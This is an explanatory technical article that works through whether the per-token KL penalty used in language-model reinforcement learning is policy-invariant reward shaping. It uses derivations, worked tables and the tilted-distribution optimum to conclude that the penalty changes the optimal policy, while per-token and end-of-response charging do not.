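# Does the per-token KL penalty act as reward shaping that changes how a fine-tuned language model behaves?

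## What is the per-token KL penalty, and what is reward shaping?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Developers first train a model to predict existing text. Many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable.

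Training on the score alone can ruin a model, because text can score well without being something anyone wants to read. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. At each token, they subtract a per-token KL penalty from the reward, based on how far the model's probability for that token has moved from the frozen copy's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems trained on human feedback use some form of KL penalty. However, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the motivation for it as "not widely understood".

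Reinforcement learning has long used extra rewards to guide a learner, a practice called reward shaping, and one family of these rewards provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The per-token KL penalty resembles shaping because it adds a small signal at every step to a reward that otherwise arrives only at the end. It is uncertain whether the penalty is only a training aid, like that family of rewards, or a second objective that makes training maximise something other than the reward.

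### Text as a sequence of decisions

The policy, written π, is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the policy at the start of training. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) set out the correspondence with reinforcement learning that later work on text has mostly kept. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the response tokens so far, together called the prefix. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, so it is deterministic, and the only randomness comes from sampling the token from the policy. The episode ends at an end token or a length limit.

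*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the reward model scores only complete responses. The task reward, R, is therefore given at the end token, and earlier tokens receive none.

R has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then computes R. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

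Two training algorithms also recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a model to predict the reward still to come from each prefix, makes tokens more probable when they lead to more reward than predicted, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group, so it doesn't need the predictor.

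One can also treat the whole response as a single action, as Lambert does, so that there is one decision per prompt. A per-token penalty only makes sense when each token is a separate action, because treating the response as one action leaves only one point at which to apply a penalty.

### Log-ratio, KL divergence and nats

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to token a after prefix s. The log-ratio of that token is

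log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

with the natural logarithm. It is positive where the policy makes the token more probable than the reference model does, zero where the two agree, and negative where the policy makes it less probable.

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question and only two first tokens are possible. The policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.10, for "Yes" and log 0.5, or about −0.69, for "No". The KL divergence at this prefix is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Individual log-ratios can be negative, but their average under the policy never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

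The order of the two models matters, since averaging log(π_ref/π) with the reference model's probabilities gives 0.33 nats in the same example. The first quantity, KL(π‖π_ref), is the KL to the reference, which most papers call reverse KL. The second, KL(π_ref‖π), is the KL from the reference, or forward KL. Lambert notes that practitioners loosely call KL a "distance", although it doesn't meet the formal definition of one. The usual penalty is the KL to the reference, which grows large when the policy puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

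### The charge, token by token

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalty once, for a whole response y to a prompt x:

R − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The coefficient β sets the price, in reward, of one nat of departure from the reference model. PPO-style training usually hands out the same charge in instalments. If the response has T tokens, the reward at token t is

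r_t = −β · log [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ], for every t before T

and the last token receives R minus its own charge.

The instalments add up to the single charge, and the reason is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out how small such products get: nine tokens at one chance in 32,000 each come to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of manageable numbers. Applying this to both models and subtracting gives

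Σ_t log [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ] = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

for every response, whatever the two models are.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the response consists of "Yes", a full stop and the end token. The task reward R is 1, and β = 0.1.

| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Charge | Reward at this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.110 | −0.110 |
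| full stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| end token | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.069 | 1.069 |
| whole response | 0.216 | 0.144 | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.959 |

The last row comes from the two models' probabilities for the complete response. The policy makes the response 1.5 times as probable as the reference model does, log 1.5 is 0.41, and a tenth of that is 0.041. The three per-token penalties add up to the same figure. One of them is negative because the policy is less likely than the reference model to stop after two tokens, so a sample that does stop there gets a slightly higher reward.

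The total penalty, averaged over many responses, is β times the KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Brown and colleagues write this whole-response KL as the sum of the next-token KLs at each prefix, averaged over the prefixes that the policy reaches.

All of this assumes that a penalty counts the same wherever in the response it falls. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ below 1, the per-token penalties no longer add up to the single penalty for the whole response. RLHF normally sets γ = 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but Jaques and colleagues trained their main model with γ = 0.5, at which a penalty ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value.

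Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. They had rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's own samples had a standard deviation of 1, so each nat of KL reduced the reward by 0.1 standard deviations for news and 0.03 for Reddit. With β fixed, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target KL and let the training code change β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. The target was 10 nats for continuations with positive sentiment and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. At 10 nats, a typical 24-token continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

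### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. Jaques and colleagues took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises reward while being penalised for deviating from a prior policy, and first applied it to melodies. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then tuned it with rewards for obeying rules of music theory, using a frozen copy of the network as the prior. The tuning had the intended effect, reducing the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches from 63% to almost none.

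In a comparison run, the team trained the network on the music rules alone. It drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 0.026 per note, which is no better than chance with 38 possible actions at each step. Its notes still followed the rules, but by the frozen copy's measure the network had lost what it had learned from real songs. The versions that kept the frozen copy's probabilities in the reward all stayed closer to the data.

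The log-ratio penalty can be written as a bonus with two parts, log π_ref − log π. The first part favours tokens that are probable under the reference model. The second favours tokens that are improbable under the policy, and its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version with only the first part. Its optimal policy is deterministic, always choosing the single best note, which they considered a poor fit for generating music or text.

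Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and gave several reasons for it. One was that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. Another was that the reward model was trained on human judgements of ordinary samples, so its scores mean little on text unlike anything the labellers saw. In a run without the penalty, for example, the model was asked to continue a passage of fiction in a positive tone and produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

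Their remaining reason is the most relevant to whether the penalty is harmless. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and relevant to the passage. The penalty was part of the definition of these tasks, so we would want it to change which policy is best.

An accident in the same project showed how limited that contribution is. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was still pulled towards natural language. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text. The penalty keeps the output similar to the reference model's text, but the quality of the output depends on the reward.

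### Reward shaping

Reward shaping addresses a different problem, slow learning. A learner rewarded only at the end of a long task may need a huge number of attempts to find out which early steps helped. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, define shaping as giving additional rewards to improve learning, and warn that doing this naively can change which policy is optimal.

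The standard cautionary example of reward shaping is a simulated bicycle. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gives a net reward of 1, so the agent can collect more reward by moving back and forth forever than by going to the goal.

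We can fix this by assigning a number to each position and making the extra reward for a step equal to the change in that number. If successive positions have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. The learner still gets a hint at every step but can no longer collect extra reward by going back and forth.

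Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this in general. Let Φ, the potential, be any function of the state, and add to each reward the amount

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Under mild conditions on how episodes end, a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. A change to the reward with this property is called policy-invariant. The theorem's converse is that potential-based shaping is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that is policy-invariant in every environment. Any other addition may produce a worse policy unless more is known about the environment. The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning and waste exploration (Brown University course slides, 2024).

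### Two separate questions

It is easy to ask whether the per-token KL penalty is "just shaping" and mean either of two things.

One question is whether, once a developer has decided to penalize departures from the reference model, it matters if the penalty is applied at each token or as one sum at the end. By the chain rule, the per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. With γ = 1, every response therefore ends with the same total either way, so each policy has the same expected total and the same policy is best under both schemes. Learning may still go differently, since a penalty applied at the token that caused it gives the algorithm more information about where the departure happened.

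The other question is whether the best policy with a KL penalty, however the penalty is applied, matches the best policy without one. The chain rule doesn't answer this, but a small calculation suggests that they differ. Suppose the best response to some prompt gets a reward 0.4 higher than the reference model's average, and the reference model writes it 1% of the time. Without a penalty, always giving that response is optimal. With β = 0.1, always giving it incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, which is more than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the unchanged reference model scores higher. The optimal policy under the penalty lies somewhere between these two, but the penalty has made a previously optimal policy suboptimal, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

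## Is the penalty policy-invariant shaping?

Adding the KL penalty changes which policies are optimal, whatever the task reward is, so the penalty is not policy-invariant shaping. Applying a given penalty token by token instead of once at the end does not change which policies are optimal. Both results follow from calculating what potential-based shaping adds to the total reward of an episode that ends.

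### The shaping theorem when episodes end

Take a response of T tokens. Let s_1 be the prompt, s_t the prefix before token t, and s_{T+1} the finished response. With γ = 1, shaping adds Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward for token t, and over the whole response the additions come to

[Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + [Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + [Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_1)

The intermediate potentials cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last. The policy can't affect Φ(s_1), which depends only on the prompt. If Φ also has the same value at every finished response to that prompt, shaping adds the same constant to every response's total reward. Every policy's expected return then shifts by that constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This proves the theorem for finite episodes, and the proof covers suboptimal policies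 as well as optimal ones.

The shaping rewards from any prefix s to the end of the response sum to Φ(end) − Φ(s), whichever token comes next, so shaping doesn't change how tokens compare at any prefix either. Klassen presents the proof in this step-by-step form, in which shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is higher by d at one finished response, y, than at another, z. If the task reward favours z by d/2, then z is the better response without shaping, but y is better with it. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to preserve the best response for every task reward only if all finished responses have the same potential.

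As Klassen presents it, the undiscounted theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell assumes that every episode finishes in a single absorbing state, and so with the same potential. In practice, training episodes stop in many different states, which can have different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One action leads to a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a state with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting potential is 0. With γ = 1, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the action with reward 0. It makes the same mistake for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

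Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the end can have mismatched potentials too. The 2017 paper instead sets Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops because time ran out. For a language model, Φ must therefore be zero at the end of every response, whether the response reaches its end token or the length limit cuts it off. With γ = 1, any other shared constant would work as well as zero.

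### The part of the penalty that is an ordinary reward

With β included, the two-part form of the penalty from the previous section is

−β log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = β log π_ref(a | s) − β log π(a | s)

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the RLHF objective this way, with β log π_ref as a reward at every token and the remaining term as an entropy bonus. The first term is an ordinary reward because the reference model is frozen, so its value depends only on the prefix and the token.

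It also fits the shaping formula exactly. Let the potential of a prefix be

Φ(s) = β log π_ref(response so far | prompt)

which is zero at the prompt, where the response is still empty. By the chain rule, appending token a changes this potential by β log π_ref(a | s), which is the reward in question. In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, with β = 0.1, the potential goes from 0 to −0.161 after "Yes", to −0.183 after the full stop and to −0.194 after the end token, and each drop equals the reward for that token.

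The same construction works for any token reward, so it does not show that this half of the penalty is harmless shaping. Given a reward f(s, a), define Φ(s) as the sum of f over the tokens written so far. This is a function of the state because the prefix contains all of those tokens. If a developer gives one point for every comma, the potential is the number of commas so far, and the reward for each token is exactly a difference of potentials. A policy trained on this reward would still fill the page with commas.

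A bicycle rider can reach the same position by many routes, but the potential must assign that position one number regardless of the route. The added rewards therefore have to cancel around every loop, which is how the Brown University slides explain the undiscounted case. A growing text never returns to an earlier prefix, so there are no loops around which rewards must cancel. Any added rewards for text can therefore be written as a difference of potentials, and the guarantee depends entirely on the end states.

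Okudo and Yamada (2021) prove in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the potential depends on the whole history of visited states, such as a fixed bonus multiplied by the number of subgoals reached. Their proof sums over an infinite future, in which discounting shrinks the final potential to zero. It does not get around this problem here, because a response has a last token, and with γ = 1 the potential at that token counts in full.

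The reference term fails the end-state condition because its potential at a finished response y is β log π_ref(y | x), which differs between responses with different reference probabilities. In the example, the reference model gives "Yes." a probability of 0.144. If it is equally likely to end the response this way after "No", then "No." has a probability of 0.576. That is four times as high, so the final potential of "No." is higher by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139. This difference would outweigh a task reward that favours "Yes." by 0.1, but not one that favours it by 1.

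We could try to fix this by having all finished responses lead to one shared "done" state with a single potential. The last step would then have to bring every response from its own potential to the shared one. If Φ(done) = 0, the reward on the final token would have to add back everything the reference term had subtracted up to that point, but the actual penalty doesn't do this.

Some shaping methods in reinforcement learning do cancel their added rewards at the end of an episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds an exploration bonus at each step and subtracts the accumulated total at the last step. This preserves the optimal policies but can make learning harder. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the game's own rewards are very rare, neither this method nor two other existing optimality-preserving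 methods did better than leaving the exploration bonus in place. The paper's new method did. It doesn't subtract the total at the end, and adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is best. Canceling the KL penalty at the end would also defeat its purpose, since the total penalty on every response would be zero and nothing would keep the final policy near the reference model.

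### The entropy bonus changes every optimum

Because the reference term fails the end-state condition, it changes the best policy for some task rewards. This failure alone doesn't show that it does so for all of them. Forbes and colleagues prove that, in a particular environment, an added reward can preserve the optimal policies without being a difference of potentials that meets the end-state condition. The entropy bonus rules out this exception for real reward models.

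Without a penalty, a policy's score is the average reward of its responses, so a policy is optimal exactly when it produces only highest-reward responses. If several responses tie for the highest reward, an optimal policy can divide probability among them in any proportion.

Under the penalty, giving any response a probability of zero is a mistake. Take a policy p that never produces some response z, and let J(p) be its penalised score. Change it so that it produces z with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves as before. The score changes by

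ε · [ R(z) + β log π_ref(z | x) − J(p) ] + β · [ −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε) ]

The first bracket is a fixed number, possibly a large negative one, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to ε. The second bracket is the entropy gained by adding a new option, and its ratio to ε grows without limit as ε approaches zero. For a small enough ε, this gain therefore outweighs any loss from the first bracket. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so log π_ref(z | x) is finite and the argument applies to every response.

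An optimal policy under the penalty therefore gives every response some probability. If the task reward varies between responses, no policy can be optimal both with and without the penalty. If the reward is the same for every response, every policy is optimal without the penalty, but only the reference model is optimal with it, because any departure from the reference model increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The penalty changes the set of optimal policies in both cases. The new optimum is the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward.

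This matters less in practice when reward differences are large relative to β. In a simplified version of the example, "Yes" and "No" are the only complete responses, their reference probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and β = 0.1. If "Yes" has a reward of 0.2 and "No" has a reward of 0, always answering "Yes" scores 0.2 − 0.1 × log 5, or 0.039, after the KL penalty. Answering "No" one time in ten raises the score to 0.065. If the reward for "Yes" is 1 instead, sometimes answering "No" raises the score only when the probability of "No" is below about 0.05%. The theorem still holds in that case, but few users would notice the difference.

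Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even in problems with an entropy bonus. The theorem applies to adding shaping to a problem that already includes the bonus, not to adding the bonus itself, so it is not evidence that the penalty is harmless.

### Charging at each token or once at the end

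The telescoping sum also gives a positive result about two schedules for the penalty, which can be applied token by token or all at once on the last token. By the chain rule, both schedules give every response the same total penalty. The penalty on token t, written c_t, is β times the token's log-ratio.

The reward under per-token charging minus the reward under the single charge is −c_t at every token before the last. At the last token, per-token charging subtracts only c_T, while the single charge subtracts c_1 + … + c_T, so the difference is +(c_1 + … + c_{T−1}).

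These differences are potential-based shaping. Let Φ be minus the total of the charges so far for an unfinished prefix, and zero for a finished response. Each token before the last then changes Φ by −c_t, and the last token returns Φ to zero by adding back the total charged before it, which matches the differences above. Φ is also zero at the prompt, before any charges, so the differences sum to zero for every response.

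The three-token response from the previous section, with a task reward of 1, shows the cancellation.

| Token | Reward, charged per token | Reward, charged once | Difference | Φ after this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.110 | 0 | −0.110 | −0.110 |
| full stop | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.110 |
| end token | 1.069 | 0.959 | 0.110 | 0 |
| whole response | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.000 | |

With γ = 1, every policy therefore has the same expected return under both schedules. So the schedules share an optimum, and any suboptimal policy falls short of it by the same amount under both.

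The two schedules differ in the return that remains partway through a response. If the whole KL penalty is applied at the end, the remaining return includes the penalty for tokens already written, so a value predictor like the one PPO trains has to estimate that penalty too. If the penalty is applied per token, the remaining return excludes the penalty for past tokens. That past penalty is the same whichever token comes next, so including it can't change which token is best, but it can make the return harder to predict. The per-token schedule is shaping in the sense that it can help learning without changing the objective.

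### A reward that depends on the policy

One objection to treating the KL penalty as reward shaping is that it depends on the policy. In the standard theorem, the same action in the same state earns the same reward under every policy. The KL penalty for a token depends on π(a | s), the probability that the current policy gave to that token, so two policies that write identical text can receive different rewards for it.

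The objection is right about the entropy term, and ignoring that term leads to a wrong answer. In the two-response example, where "Yes" has a task reward of 0.2, a policy that answers "Yes" 90% of the time receives a penalty of 0.150 for that answer, leaving 0.050. "No" has no task reward, but it is much rarer than under the reference model, so its penalty is negative and its total is 0.208. If we froze these totals and treated them as an ordinary reward, the best policy would be to answer "No" every time. But the penalty changes with the policy, and the true penalised score of always answering "No" is −0.022, which is worse than the original policy's 0.065. The penalised objective can therefore favour a mixture over any single response, which no fixed reward can do, because a policy's score under a fixed reward is a plain average over responses and always giving the best one is never worse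 than mixing.

The objection does not affect the proofs above, because they do not assume a fixed reward. The proof that the penalty changes the optimum compares the penalised scores of whole policies, each computed with that policy's own penalties. The two schedules are equivalent because, for any policy, they give each response the same total. The two objectives are therefore the same function of the policy.

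Training adds one complication, which is that the policy changes as it learns. The running total of charges at a given prefix therefore changes too, so the potential is not a fixed function of the state. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, studied potentials that change during learning. Their shaping reward for moving from state s at time t to state s′ at time t′ is

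γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

with each potential evaluated at the time when the learner visits the state. The sum still telescopes, because the value added on arriving in a state is the same number as the value subtracted on leaving it. Some earlier researchers had argued that a learner could not settle until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko's proof needs no such condition, and they demonstrated the result with random potentials that never stabilised.

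Their proof, like Okudo and Yamada's, assumes an infinite horizon, so a finite response must also meet the end-state condition. The running total of charges meets it at every stage of training, because the total is zero at the prompt under any policy and we defined it as zero at every finished response. The only requirement is that all the charges for a response must be computed with the same version of the policy. If code computed some with the policy that wrote the response and others with a later version, the two schedules could give different totals.

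With a fixed potential, shaping has the same effect on a value-based learner as raising its initial value estimates by Φ. Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence breaks once the potential varies, because initial estimates don't include later changes. Applying the KL penalty at each token therefore helps the learner beyond giving it better initial estimates.

### Can any reward be turned into shaping?

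One further route might seem to rescue the penalty. Potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, an extension that Behboudian and colleagues trace to earlier work by Wiewiora and colleagues. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. If we sum this from state s onwards, with the end term gone, what remains is −Φ(s, a). This amount differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. The learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates before choosing, and only with that correction does it recover the original best policy.

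Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, wanted to let an expert reward particular actions directly. They pointed out that setting the potential Φ to 1 for a favoured action and to 0 everywhere else would punish that action, because with γ = 1 taking it earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1. They instead trained a second value function on the negative of the expert's reward and used its changing estimates as the potential. Once those estimates converge, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. They also argued that the learner needs to correct only for the potential's initial values. If so, starting the potential at zero would make any correction unnecessary, and an arbitrary reward could be added without altering the best policy.

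That claim is too strong to be true. If it were correct, any added reward, including a per-token KL penalty, could be recast as shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the expert's reward is −2 times the task reward. After convergence, the learner receives on average the task reward minus twice the task reward, so it maximises the negative of the task reward and can't also be learning the best policy for the task.

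Behboudian and colleagues traced the error to the correction that uses the initial potential, which is valid only for the first state and action the learner visits. At every later step the bias is the current potential, which is no longer zero. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, and raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, which would not have exposed the problem. Correcting for the current potential instead let the learner find the best route, but it then learned more slowly than an unshaped learner, even when the advice was good.

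The KL penalty raises the same problem as the expert's reward. After any prefix, each possible next token has an immediate penalty and an expected future penalty, and their sum varies from token to token. To recover the unpenalised optimum, a developer would have to cancel this sum whenever the model chooses a token. In ordinary use, the model samples from the trained policy without this correction, so the penalty still affects its choices.

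Behboudian and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner estimates the task's values as usual, and the advice biases its choice of actions by an amount that falls steadily to zero before training ends. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to lower β to zero during training and then continue training until the policy reached the optimum for the task reward alone. Ziegler and colleagues varied β in some runs, but they did it to hold the KL near a target, which keeps the policy from settling at that optimum.

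## Which policy does the penalty select?

For a given prompt, exactly one policy has the highest penalised score:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

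### Deriving the optimum

A policy isn't optimal if it can still gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. Adding probability to response y changes the score at the rate

R(y) − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − β

and no move helps once this rate is the same for every response. The final β is the same for all of them, so at the optimum the reward minus the penalty must equal one constant, c, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp((R(y) − c)/β), and these probabilities sum to one only if c = β log Z.

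Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives R(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised score J of any policy π gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Every other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence to π\*. The proof assumes that β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

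### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink recommendation and only three responses are possible. The reference model answers "Water" with probability 0.6, "Green tea" with 0.3 and "Green juice" with 0.1. The three responses earn rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, respectively.

| β | Water | Green tea | Green juice | Mean reward | KL to the reference (nats) | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
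| 10 | 0.585 | 0.307 | 0.108 | 1.261 | 0.001 | 1.256 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 1.380 | 0.068 | 1.312 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1.990 | 2.18 | 1.772 |
| no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 2 |

At β = 10, the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference model, whose mean reward is 1.25. At β = 1, "Water" is still the most common answer, although it has the lowest reward. At β = 0.1, the policy recommends juice 98% of the time.

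The row for β = 1 also shows the condition from the derivation. "Green juice" has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(0.199/0.1), or 0.688. "Water" has a reward of 1 and a penalty of −0.312, because the policy gives it less often than the reference model does. The reward minus the penalty is 1.312 for both, and for "Green tea" as well.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

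π\*(y) / π\*(z) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(z) ] · exp( [R(y) − R(z)] / β )

In the earlier case, the reference model writes a response 1% of the time. If every other response has a reward 0.4 lower and β = 0.1, then under this rule the response's odds rise by a factor of e⁴, from 1:99 to about 55:99, so the optimal policy writes it 36% of the time.

Only the ratio R/β appears in these formulas, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Under a KL penalty with fixed β, rescaling the reward can change the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer list scale among the differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy, which is true of plain reward maximisation without the penalty.

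### Responses with equal reward

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor in the odds rule is 1, so they keep their reference proportions. A response that was three times as likely as another remains three times as likely, whatever β is. This holds even if the responses differ in length.

This matters most in RLVR, where many different answers can all receive the full reward. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In one example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The penalty creates this preference among correct answers at any positive β, however small, but not when β is exactly zero.

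Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in a toy problem with 100 actions, including two separate groups of rewarded actions. GRPO with any positive β kept both groups. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer, collapsed onto one group at every β. They traced the difference to the methods' optimal policies, since the copy favours answers similar to the one it was shown.

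Real training can miss the optimum, however. A neural network may be unable to represent π\* exactly, and the objective then ranks only the policies the network can represent. Dymetman compares two such policies in the example above. One is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Calculating their scores shows that the second policy ranks higher when β is below about 0.064. So lowering β moves the ideal optimum towards the filtered model but can push a model that can't represent that optimum towards repeating one answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained using GRPO with a KL penalty still explored relatively few kinds of route through a graph, and that adding a reward for variety helped.

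The benefit of keeping the reference proportions also depends on how good the reference model is. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On one planning task, the initial model already gave varied solutions, scoring 0.91 on the study's diversity measure. After training with β = 0.3, the model scored 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same β solved only 20.7% of problems in eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. This may be partly due to the odds rule. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 28, so a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would still have a success rate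 below 3% per attempt at the optimum.

### The same optimum, token by token

A language model needs next-token probabilities that multiply out to π\*. These depend on the soft value of each prefix s, which is the best achievable future reward minus future KL charges:

V(s) = β log E[ exp(R/β) ]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model would continue from s. At the prompt, V equals β log Z, the optimal penalised score. At a finished response it equals R.

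To find the optimal probability of token a after s, add up π\* over all responses that begin with s followed by a, and divide by the total for all responses that begin with s. Z cancels, as does the reference model's probability of reaching s, which leaves

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( [V(after) − V(before)] / β )

where "before" is the prefix s and "after" is s with a appended. The optimal log-ratio at a token is therefore the change in soft value divided by β. It is large where one token greatly changes the prospects of the response and zero where a token makes no difference.

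Treating each word as a token and ignoring the end token, the drinks example at β = 1 works out as follows.

| Token | V before | V after | Log-ratio | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | 1.312 | 1.000 | −0.312 | 0.60 | 0.439 |
| "Green" | 1.312 | 1.650 | 0.338 | 0.40 | 0.561 |
| "tea", after "Green" | 1.650 | 1.500 | −0.150 | 0.75 | 0.645 |
| "juice", after "Green" | 1.650 | 2.000 | 0.350 | 0.25 | 0.355 |

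Multiplying 0.561 by 0.355 gives 0.199, the probability of "Green juice" in the earlier table.

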